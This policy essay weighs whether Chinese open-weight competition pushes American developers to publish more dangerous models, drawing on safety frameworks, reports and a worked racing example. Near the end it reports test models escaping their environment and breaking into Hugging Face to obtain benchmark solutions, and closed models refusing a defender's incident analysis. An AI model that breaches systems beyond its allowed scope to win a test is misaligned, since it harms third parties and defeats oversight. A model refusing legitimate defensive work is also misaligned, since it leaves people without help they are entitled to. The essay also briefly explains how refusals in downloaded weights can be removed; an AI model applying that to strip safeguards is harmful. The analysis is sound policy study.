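# Does competition with Chinese open models raise American release thresholds?

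## Open-weight models, release thresholds and Chinese competition

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and both they and officials in Washington now see the Chinese lead in open models as a problem. Trying to match that lead raises a safety concern, because AI developers have promised extra precautions for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and most of those precautions do not work on a model that anyone can download. The question is whether competition with China leads American developers to publish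 the weights of models that are closer to that level of danger, or past it.

### What publishing the weights does

Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further on their own material (fine-tuning), or build it into a product and sell it. None of this requires the original training data or code, which often stay private, so "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though journalists and officials often use "open source" for both. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on China's open-weight developers, uses the narrower term, and Stanford HAI describes model release as a gradient. Publishing the weights is the step on that gradient that matters most for misuse,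 because the developer then loses control of the model.

A developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. It can delete the file from its own page, but the copies remain, and nothing stops people from passing them on. If a developer underestimates a closed model's abilities, it can ban accounts, patch weaknesses overnight or withdraw the product once someone notices. An open model can also become more dangerous after release, since users can connect it to better tools or train it on data that its developer never tested it with.

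People who hold a model's weights can undo the safeguards inside it. A model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in a late stage of training, when the developer trains it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. This leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can undo the refusals by training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. They can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that goes with refusing. Filters outside the model, such as a separate program that reads each request and blocks some of them, work only if the person running the model installs them. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to begin with. This is harder to undo, although a determined user can supply the missing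 material.

### Thresholds written for closed products

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written into a developer's safety policy, at which the developer must add safeguards. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated these policies in 2025 and noted that most such efforts remain voluntary.

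The best-known thresholds are OpenAI's. The company first published its policy in December 2023 and rewrote it as version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rewrite has two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical capability could open routes that have no precedent. In biology and cybersecurity the definitions come to this:

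| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
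| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| What OpenAI requires | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |

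OpenAI has applied these definitions to its own models. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In its September 1 statement, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company repeated the Critical cyber definition in nearly the same words and announced that a model called Astra was the first to meet it. It released Astra as a closed product two days later.

When a closed model crosses a threshold, the company works on protections and releases the model once it judges them good enough. Astra had several layers of protection. It was trained to refuse more, and in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) it refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers monitor for abuse, and other systems check for it afterwards. Accounts that seem risky face stricter refusals, and at first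 only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber functions. Monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task midway. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

If OpenAI had published the weights instead, the classifiers, account checks, restricted access and monitoring would have stayed on its servers. Only the trained refusals would have been included in the download, and they already let through about one test request in twelve before anyone tried to train them away. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company strengthened the encryption and protection of the model's weights when it first suspected that Astra was Critical. Those protections would have been pointless once anyone could download the weights.

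A developer whose closed model reaches High must therefore add safeguards. But if no available safeguard for an open model survives the download, High becomes a release threshold, meaning the level of dangerous capability above which the developer will not publish the weights. This consequence is not in OpenAI's table but follows from combining the safeguard requirement with the way open models work. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A developer of open models with the same doubt has far fewer safeguards to add. It can test more harshly, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models for misuse before publishing them, but it must then decide whether to publish.

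### Marginal risk, fixed rules and relative rules

Some people reject the rule that an open model above a set level of capability must stay unpublished. They argue that the decision should depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen adds little risk if a textbook or a freely downloadable model explains it equally well.

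The answer then depends on what the threshold compares a model with. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses "tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT. This is a fixed rule, meaning that it compares a model with a set level of danger, so a strong Chinese release in 2026 does not change the test.

A relative rule sets a limit that moves with the models already available, or with the current frontier (the most capable models in existence, open or closed). OpenAI's policy also contains a rule of this kind. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards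 at a more protective level. The clause loosens the safeguards that a dangerous model needs without changing the definition of "dangerous". That distinction makes almost no difference for an open model, which can carry few safeguards.

Suppose a reliable test scored a model's danger from 0 to 100. A fixed rule might forbid publishing any model that scores above 60, while a relative rule might allow up to 5 points more than the most dangerous open model available. If that model scores 50, the relative limit is 55, which is stricter than the fixed one. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 62, the relative limit rises to 67 while the fixed limit stays at 60. A relative rule can therefore be stricter than a fixed one, but its limit depends on what other companies release, including the least cautious company.

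The definition of "available" also matters. A closed model rated High does not give everyone High capability, because classifiers and account checks limit what its users can do. Comparing a new open model with it would therefore understate what publication adds. OpenAI's phrase "without comparable safeguards" partly guards against this mistake, but a looser rule that lets a company publish any capability frontier models already have does not.

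### How Chinese developers took the lead

Chinese laboratories started behind American ones. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese developers then built their first language models on Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight family. Their standing changed in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, published R1, a model that reasons in intermediate steps before answering. Its ability and efficiency shocked investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in American stock market history.

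Other Chinese companies also released model weights. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released its Qwen3 family in April 2025, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters. Moonshot AI followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, began publishing the weights of some of its flagship models. A year after R1, the essay *China’s open-source bet* listed Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot, Qwen and MiniMax among the companies that had copied DeepSeek's approach. Z.ai had reached GLM-5.2 by the time Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026.

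By December 2025, Stanford HAI judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts. According to Brookings, Chinese models generally trail the best American ones but offer about 90 percent of the capability at a fraction of the cost. The two assessments are compatible because the best American models are closed, so China trails at the frontier overall while leading in open-weight models.

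Tech Policy Press lists several motives for giving such models away. Open releases win goodwill and attention, which helps startups attract investors and staff, and people who build on Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for a Chinese company to serve many users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes state support for open weights as a deliberate response to the same shortage. The American companies have the opposite incentive because they have more computing power and sell access to it, and they keep even their trailing models closed.

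Adoption has followed. The USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, reported in *Two Loops* (2026) that Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, in March 2026. It had more than 100,000 derivatives, which are versions that people have fine-tuned or otherwise adapted. That count is better evidence of developers' habits than of how much the models are used, since many derivatives surely have few users. Paying companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

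American firms are concerned because free Chinese models undercut their prices. A company will struggle to charge a premium for the best model if most customers find a free one good enough. Officials at the USCC have a wider concern, that adoption helps China improve its models, which brings further adoption, and that this loop gives China a way to lead in AI despite its lack of chips. Williams (2026) suggests in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Stanford HAI adds that the spread of Chinese models may change which countries rely on whose technology.

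These complaints call for a more useful American open model, not a more dangerous one, but usefulness and danger are hard to separate, especially in software. The evaluations that made OpenAI suspect a Critical rating for Astra showed large advances in both agentic coding (writing software with little supervision) and cybersecurity. An American company that wants programmers to prefer its open model to Qwen or Kimi has to make it better at coding, which will usually also make it better at finding flaws in code.

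### Four things that "thresholds rising" could mean

The claim that competition is raising release thresholds may refer to any of four changes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Each version of the claim also requires evidence that Chinese competition caused the change, because pressure from American rivals or technical progress could produce all four.

1. *The written threshold goes up.* A developer rewrites its policy so that it may release a model it would previously have held back. Successive versions of the policy show this openly. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", and would now consider "high risk" models with suitable precautions and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar. Part of that contrast is an effect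 of scoring, since the 2023 policy rated models after safeguards and the new one rates capability before them. The clause about rivals is a real loosening. It appeared three months after DeepSeek R1, but it speaks of any frontier developer and does not mention China.

2. *The threshold stays, but the developer applies it more leniently.* OpenAI's policy asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; an internal group advises on whether they do, and the company's leaders decide. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the text for leaving the required level of assurance so vague that it is not much of a commitment. Astra shows how much room there is. The policy told OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks, carried on with smaller-scale work under stricter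 controls, and released the model less than a month after first saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating. This may well have been compliance, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows the company defining new security requirements during those same weeks. Outsiders can detect leniency only by comparing test results with decisions over time, and developers do not publish all of either.

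3. *The threshold stays, and released models move closer to it.* No one breaks or bends a rule here. Models improve, so open models will approach any fixed limit even without a rival; competition would show itself in developers publishing sooner, or with less room to spare, than they otherwise would. The shrinking margin matters because tests are imprecise. Models increasingly tell test conditions from real use, Bengio and colleagues warn, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An underestimate that would be harmless for a model far below the limit can put a model just below it on the wrong side, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

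4. *Open models escape review.* The threshold remains on paper and may still bind closed models, but a company or government does not check open ones against it, as with the US government's 2026 exemption of American open models. An exemption need not lead to the release of anything dangerous, since a developer may keep a stricter rule of its own. It does mean that the developer's own rule is then the only one.

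## The case that competition raises the threshold

According to one argument, competition raises release thresholds in small steps. Two developers each want to publish the leading open model, and each judges its next release against what the other has already published. The level of danger both accept rises a little with every round, even though neither ever publishes a model far more dangerous than those people can already download.

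Weights are usually free to download, so a programmer choosing between two open models can take the more capable one at no extra charge. If most people choose this way, the second-best open model attracts few users, and an American company gains little from publishing a model weaker than the best Chinese one. It has to match or beat that model. Models that are better at coding are also better at finding flaws in code, so competing on usefulness makes the released models more dangerous.

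The rest of the argument depends on how developers decide what is safe to publish. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right test for openness. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written soon after DeepSeek published R1, applies this test to American open models and argues that the marginal risk of releasing another may be low if comparable open models already exist.

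Each Chinese release adds to the stock of comparable models, which lowers the marginal risk of the next American one. The American company can therefore publish something slightly more capable without adding more risk than it did last time. A Chinese developer can then reason the same way about the American model. After enough rounds, both sides are publishing models that neither would have considered publishing at the start. The Just Security essay also warns that treating open-source AI as a form of national power could set off a "reckless arms race".

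### Five releases to the limit

An invented example shows how quickly small steps add up. It again uses the 0-to-100 danger scale, with the fixed limit at 60 and the best available open model at 40. An American and a Chinese developer take turns publishing models, and the table gives each new model's score under three rules.

| Release | Developer | Each may exceed the best available model by 4 | Each may only match it | The American may only match; the Chinese may exceed it by 4 |
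|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | American | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Chinese | 48 | 40 | 44 |
| 3 | American | 52 | 40 | 44 |
| 4 | Chinese | 56 | 40 | 48 |
| 5 | American | 60 | 40 | 48 |

If each side may release a model that scores up to 4 points above the best one available, five releases can raise the top score from 40 to 60, which is the limit. The relative rule would also permit a sixth release at 64, because that is only 4 points above the fifth.

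Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition of the safety report that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a large increase in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. The framework has unusual standing here because staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The warning is based on reasoning about how increments add up and does not include an estimate of how much risk open releases have added so far.

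The result is different under a rule that lets a company match its rival's best open model but not exceed it. If both sides follow this rule, the best open model stays at 40 however many models they publish. If only the American company follows it, the company still matches each Chinese increase, and the limit of 60 is reached with the tenth release instead of the fifth. The American company isn't raising the level in that case, but its rule sets no maximum either, so it could publish a model at 64 once the Chinese developer had done so.

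The best available score can also rise when developers on both sides are only trying to match it. Suppose each developer aims for exactly that score, but its tests are imprecise, so the model it publishes scores 2 points higher or 2 points lower with equal odds. A higher score becomes the new one to match, while a lower score changes nothing because people can still download the stronger model. The best available score then rises by an average of 1 point per release, going from 40 to 60 in about twenty releases.

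Under a relative rule, the threshold can rise even without a rival. If a developer counts its own last model among those "already available", it can go from 40 to 60 in five releases. OpenAI avoids this by counting only other companies' models when it assesses the risk that already exists. That works as long as those models don't advance. If a Chinese developer matches each American release, the matching model becomes part of the baseline for the next American one.

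The climb stops if the comparison has a fixed date. If both developers had to compare each new model with their starting level of 40, an allowance of 4 would mean they could go no higher than 44. OpenAI's High threshold in biology works this way, with a baseline of 2021. So does the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic. Its baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

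### What developers may do when a rival goes first

Competition can push open models up to a fixed limit without anyone changing a rule. Going past the limit requires an exception, such as OpenAI's clause about rivals, for cases in which a rival has already gone past it.

Under its public summary, OpenAI can use the exception only if it confirms the facts, announces the change and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. The full text also requires it to share information showing that its safeguards are still "more protective than the other AI developer". The stated purpose of this condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", so the company had the racing argument in mind when it wrote the exception.

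These conditions make sense for closed products but are much weaker for open models. If a Chinese developer published an open model that reached High, OpenAI could train an equally capable open model to refuse harmful requests more firmly. Its safeguards would be more protective on the day of release, but anyone could remove them a week later. The only real barrier would then be the judgement about overall risk, and a marginal-risk analysis of two equally dangerous open models will tend to find that the second adds little risk.

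OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the exception. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers factors including "the baseline risk from other deployments". This covers other companies' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds and any public evidence about their safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this risk affects a decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact or summarise it, so outsiders may not learn how much a rival's model counted.

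Both provisions apply only after a rival's model has reached High. On the invented scale, with High at 60, a Chinese release that scores 48 changes nothing under OpenAI's written rules. This leaves a gap in the racing argument. Below High, OpenAI needs no exception to publish a stronger model, and it uses marginal risk only as supporting evidence, as when it compared its gpt-oss models with Chinese ones before releasing them. Once its own model reaches High, OpenAI can use the exception only if a rival's model got there first.

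The exception drew criticism when it first appeared, as Fortune reported, but OpenAI does not appear to have used it. Using it requires a public acknowledgement, and when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it applied the existing definition and called for stronger safeguards. The wording may soon change. In August the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance, had confirmed that the company would "continue to use and evolve" the older framework. If the rewrite keeps the exception but drops the requirement to stay more protective than the rival, that would be a clear case of a written threshold loosening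 under competition.

Anthropic keeps its models closed, but its policy now gives competitors a larger role than OpenAI's does. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every frontier developer, so one company may achieve little by stopping while others continue. Anthropic fears that in that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

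The current policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to do on its own. The plans that apply regardless include protections against helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and access controls for trusted users. No one could enforce these protections on an open model, so Anthropic cannot publish the weights of a model above the threshold for them without abandoning its plan.

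Anthropic considers marginal risk in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It may justify going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", even when it judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high. It must then describe how its models and protections compare with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. Chinese open releases are the best evidence that such risks are unavoidable, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

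An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors, for models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own model until it can. A rule that depends on competitors can therefore also make a company more cautious. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a close competitor has weak protections, which is the situation in the racing argument. However, Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. As of July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

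Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* from early 2025 influenced the others. Just Security compares it to its own proposal that developers assess each model in light of existing capabilities and their release plans. OpenAI credits Meta's document with helping shape its five criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with existing tools. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Without such a date, this kind of test would become a relative rule, because each release would add to the existing tools and make the next model's harm less new.

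The Chinese side has relative rules too. Tse and colleagues base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. One that equals them should get standardised evaluation, and one well below them only light measures. American companies hold the closed frontier, so as they advance, a Chinese open model of a given ability needs less scrutiny under this scheme. On the invented scale, an open model that scores 56 would need the heaviest review if the best closed model scored 50, but only light measures if it scored 80.

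Other parts of the same framework counter this drift. Under it, developers should suspend a release that crosses certain red lines, regardless of the state of the frontier. Tse and colleagues also argue that release thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control over who uses the model and how. They allow that thresholds might rise if the open community proves good at finding and countering threats. Z.ai showed some of this caution with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model first and publishing the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

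### How far the argument holds

Marginal risk is a sound measure for a single release decision, since withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can already download an equivalent one. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, made a related point about regulation in its 2024 report on open weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that if other capable countries do not restrict the publication of weights, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". An American company that only matched what was already available could defend every release by citing its low marginal risk.

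The measure fails when developers repeatedly apply it to a baseline that their own releases have helped to raise. The NTIA's point does not resolve that problem, since risks that persist can still grow. The measure also requires careful comparisons, but Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still fail to test models systematically against existing alternatives. A developer who claims low marginal risk without such tests may be relying on little more than an impression that Chinese models are about as good. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider estimating a release's effect on real-world risk complex because it depends on context.

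A model that exactly matches its rival on a single danger score can still add some risk. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups. An American model with the same abilities at an eighth of the size would bring those abilities within reach of many more people. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An American company's open model may resemble its own closed products more than any Chinese model does, so it could help people get around the safeguards on those products.

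The number of dangerous models may matter as well. Although copies survive elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from a website such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier for casual attackers. Removing a dangerous model could therefore do some good while it is the only one of its kind, but each removal achieves less once several developers have published equivalents. These effects are probably small compared with that of the first release, and they would matter most soon after it.

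Customers do not always pick the strongest model, which weakens the premise about demand. Businesses are already switching from the best American models to cheaper Chinese ones. Many users of open models want to keep sensitive data on their own machines or adapt a model to a minority language, and a smaller model may be more useful to them than the most powerful one. Licences also matter, and some, such as those for Meta's Llama models, are restrictive. An American company could therefore win users with a model that is cheaper to run or has fewer restrictions, even if it is not the most capable. No one seems to have measured how much each of these factors matters to users, so it is unclear how far behind a model can fall before people stop choosing it.

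Competition for prestige may be stronger than competition for users. An official who wants the United States to lead in open models, or an investor comparing two companies, is likely to look at capability rankings. That would push a company to exceed the best Chinese model rather than just match it, which would raise the threshold even if most developers would be content with a smaller model.

A company can also make its model as useful as a rival's but less dangerous by removing hazardous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this protected against malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful ability. The method suits biology, where few customers need the material a weapon-maker would want. It helps much less in cybersecurity, because repairing a software flaw takes nearly the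 same knowledge as exploiting it. If competition does push open models towards a dangerous level, it will probably do so in cybersecurity first. That possibility also limits any plan to lead in open models while keeping them below that level.

Finally, a race requires each side to respond to the other. Chinese developers' main reasons to publish, such as attracting investors and coping with a shortage of chips, have little to do with American open models. If they would publish their best work anyway, American developers would not change their pace by matching their releases or by holding back. An American release that exceeded the best Chinese model could still speed them up, because they could build on it, as many of them once built on Llama.

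## The case for American open models at or near the frontier

In the racing argument, a higher release threshold is a harm. Other people think American developers and officials are already too cautious about open models, and that pressure from China would push them towards a better policy. Sometimes they argue only that strong American open models should exist, and sometimes that these models should be as capable as the best closed ones. The difference matters a great deal for release thresholds, because an open model can be very useful while trailing the frontier by many months, but matching the frontier today would require a company to publish a model like Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity.

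### Publishing unless there is strong evidence of danger

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for open models at the frontier itself. It appeared in August 2025, weeks after OpenAI published its gpt-oss models. The essay notes that OpenAI approved that release partly because the models were weaker than the best closed ones, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Meta, which had long championed open models, was now also citing safety as a reason to keep its most capable ones closed. In the essay's view, the two companies were settling on an unspoken rule that open models should stay behind the frontier. It objects to that rule on three grounds.

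The main consideration is the quality of the evidence. A risk estimate depends on how likely and how severe a harm is, and on how confident anyone can be in those judgements. The author would restrict open models only if that confidence reached a minimum level and no less burdensome measure would deal with the risk. In 2025 confidence was low. The first *International AI Safety Report* had found it unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, and how much it helps anyone make a pandemic pathogen in practice.

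When tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, this rule would have a company publish the weights, while a cautious rule would have it keep them private. A company can correct a mistaken decision to withhold weights by publishing them later, but it cannot correct a mistaken release. The author accepts that withdrawal may be impossible but argues that delay also has serious drawbacks.

The essay also points to safeguards outside the model. Banks can block payments, security companies can patch flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic biology services can control access to what a weapon-maker needs. This is a fair point about biology, where an attacker has to obtain and handle materials, but it is weaker for cybersecurity, where an attacker may need little more than a computer and an unpatched target.

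Finally, the author argues that dependence on a few companies is itself a harm. If open models always trail closed ones, anyone who needs the best AI must rent it from those companies, which the author calls "digital feudalism". Customers can't examine a closed model for hidden faults, adapt it freely or verify what happens to the data they send it. The author admits that open models might not solve this, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they may stop giving them away.

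The author would still allow some restrictions. Governments could restrict technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use, as they already do with intrusion software. If necessary, the law could also require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testing bodies, and document a decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. The essay compares these duties to practice in healthcare, transport and the nuclear industry. But regulators in those fields can usually refuse approval when the tests are unconvincing. Under the essay's proposal, the developer would still decide, so outsiders might learn that a release was dangerous without being able to stop it.

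One of the essay's factual premises, that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, is now outdated. Within a year, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's production systems without human direction, and OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. The demand for confident evidence may still protect weaker open models, but in cybersecurity it no longer clearly protects models at the frontier.

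### The industry letter of July 2026

Much of the American technology industry has since endorsed open weights. The launch version of Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24 and also posted by Nvidia, has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. Anthropic, which worries that developers cannot recall or update published weights, did not sign.

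The letter's signatories warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, though they never mention China. They argue that open weights lower prices by creating competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies as well as among model developers. Customers also gain control because they can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being tied to one supplier. The signatories argue that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" when attackers use advanced AI. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

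They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They propose tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a poor guide for an open model, because other people will already have copies by the time anyone demonstrates the harm.

The letter sets no capability level above which a company should keep weights private, and it does not call for anyone to publish a frontier model. One passage recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else. OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without changing what they release, so their signatures are weak evidence that either company has raised its threshold.

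Commercial interests probably explain some of the support. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that uses its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that nobody else has. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than two dozen companies to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the number of signatories is weak evidence of how safe the releases would be.

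### Ceding the field to China

Think tanks have explicitly linked the case for American open models to competition with China. In *Model Panic*, the free-market R Street Institute asks whether restricting one company's model controls a dangerous ability or only who can use it easily. The paper's main example is Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model that found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, to give defenders a head start. Within weeks, according to R Street, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models in parallel.

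R Street's example is good evidence that restricting one model doesn't fully contain its abilities, but it doesn't show that the whole ability had spread. Finding serious flaws in software is easier when another model has just found some there. Testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests a longer delay before open models catch up. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from the previous November and February. AISI tested models one at a time, so teams of models might do better. If they do, R Street's example also weakens the case for publishing a model like Mythos, because defenders could get much of the benefit from open models they already have.

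R Street also argues that users will look elsewhere when American models become hard to obtain, because a developer in Jakarta or Nairobi will not build on technology that Washington can switch off. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, and they stayed offline for 18 days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which is free to download, within days of the order. Beijing may also restrict foreign access to China's best models, in which case American open models could be the only ones that neither government controls.

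R Street overstates how close the Chinese alternative was by placing GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was already six months old. Still, the shutdown is a better example of the harm of dependence than any available when the AI Frontiers article was written in 2025. It shows why a business would want a model that nobody can switch off, even a somewhat weaker one.

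In *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Brookings says that policies holding back American open-weight developers are the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. It wants both closed and open developers to thrive, and predicts that the world will adopt American open models if they match or surpass the best Chinese ones. The target is therefore the best Chinese open model, not the closed frontier. But as Chinese models improve, a policy of matching them sets no upper limit on how dangerous American open models could become.

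### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident that supporters of open weights cite most often began on July 9, 2026. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected them to package downloads, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke into its production systems to get them.

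Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent this material, which included real attack commands, to leading models through commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

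*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact, but does not discuss the refusals. Hugging Face's claim is easy to believe, since outside testers have also run into refusals from Claude.

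GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier when it did this work. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and the attack GLM-5.2 was analysing came from newer and stronger models. The closed models had failed because they refused, and nothing suggests that they lacked the ability. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders should have access to a capable open model, but not that the model must match the frontier.

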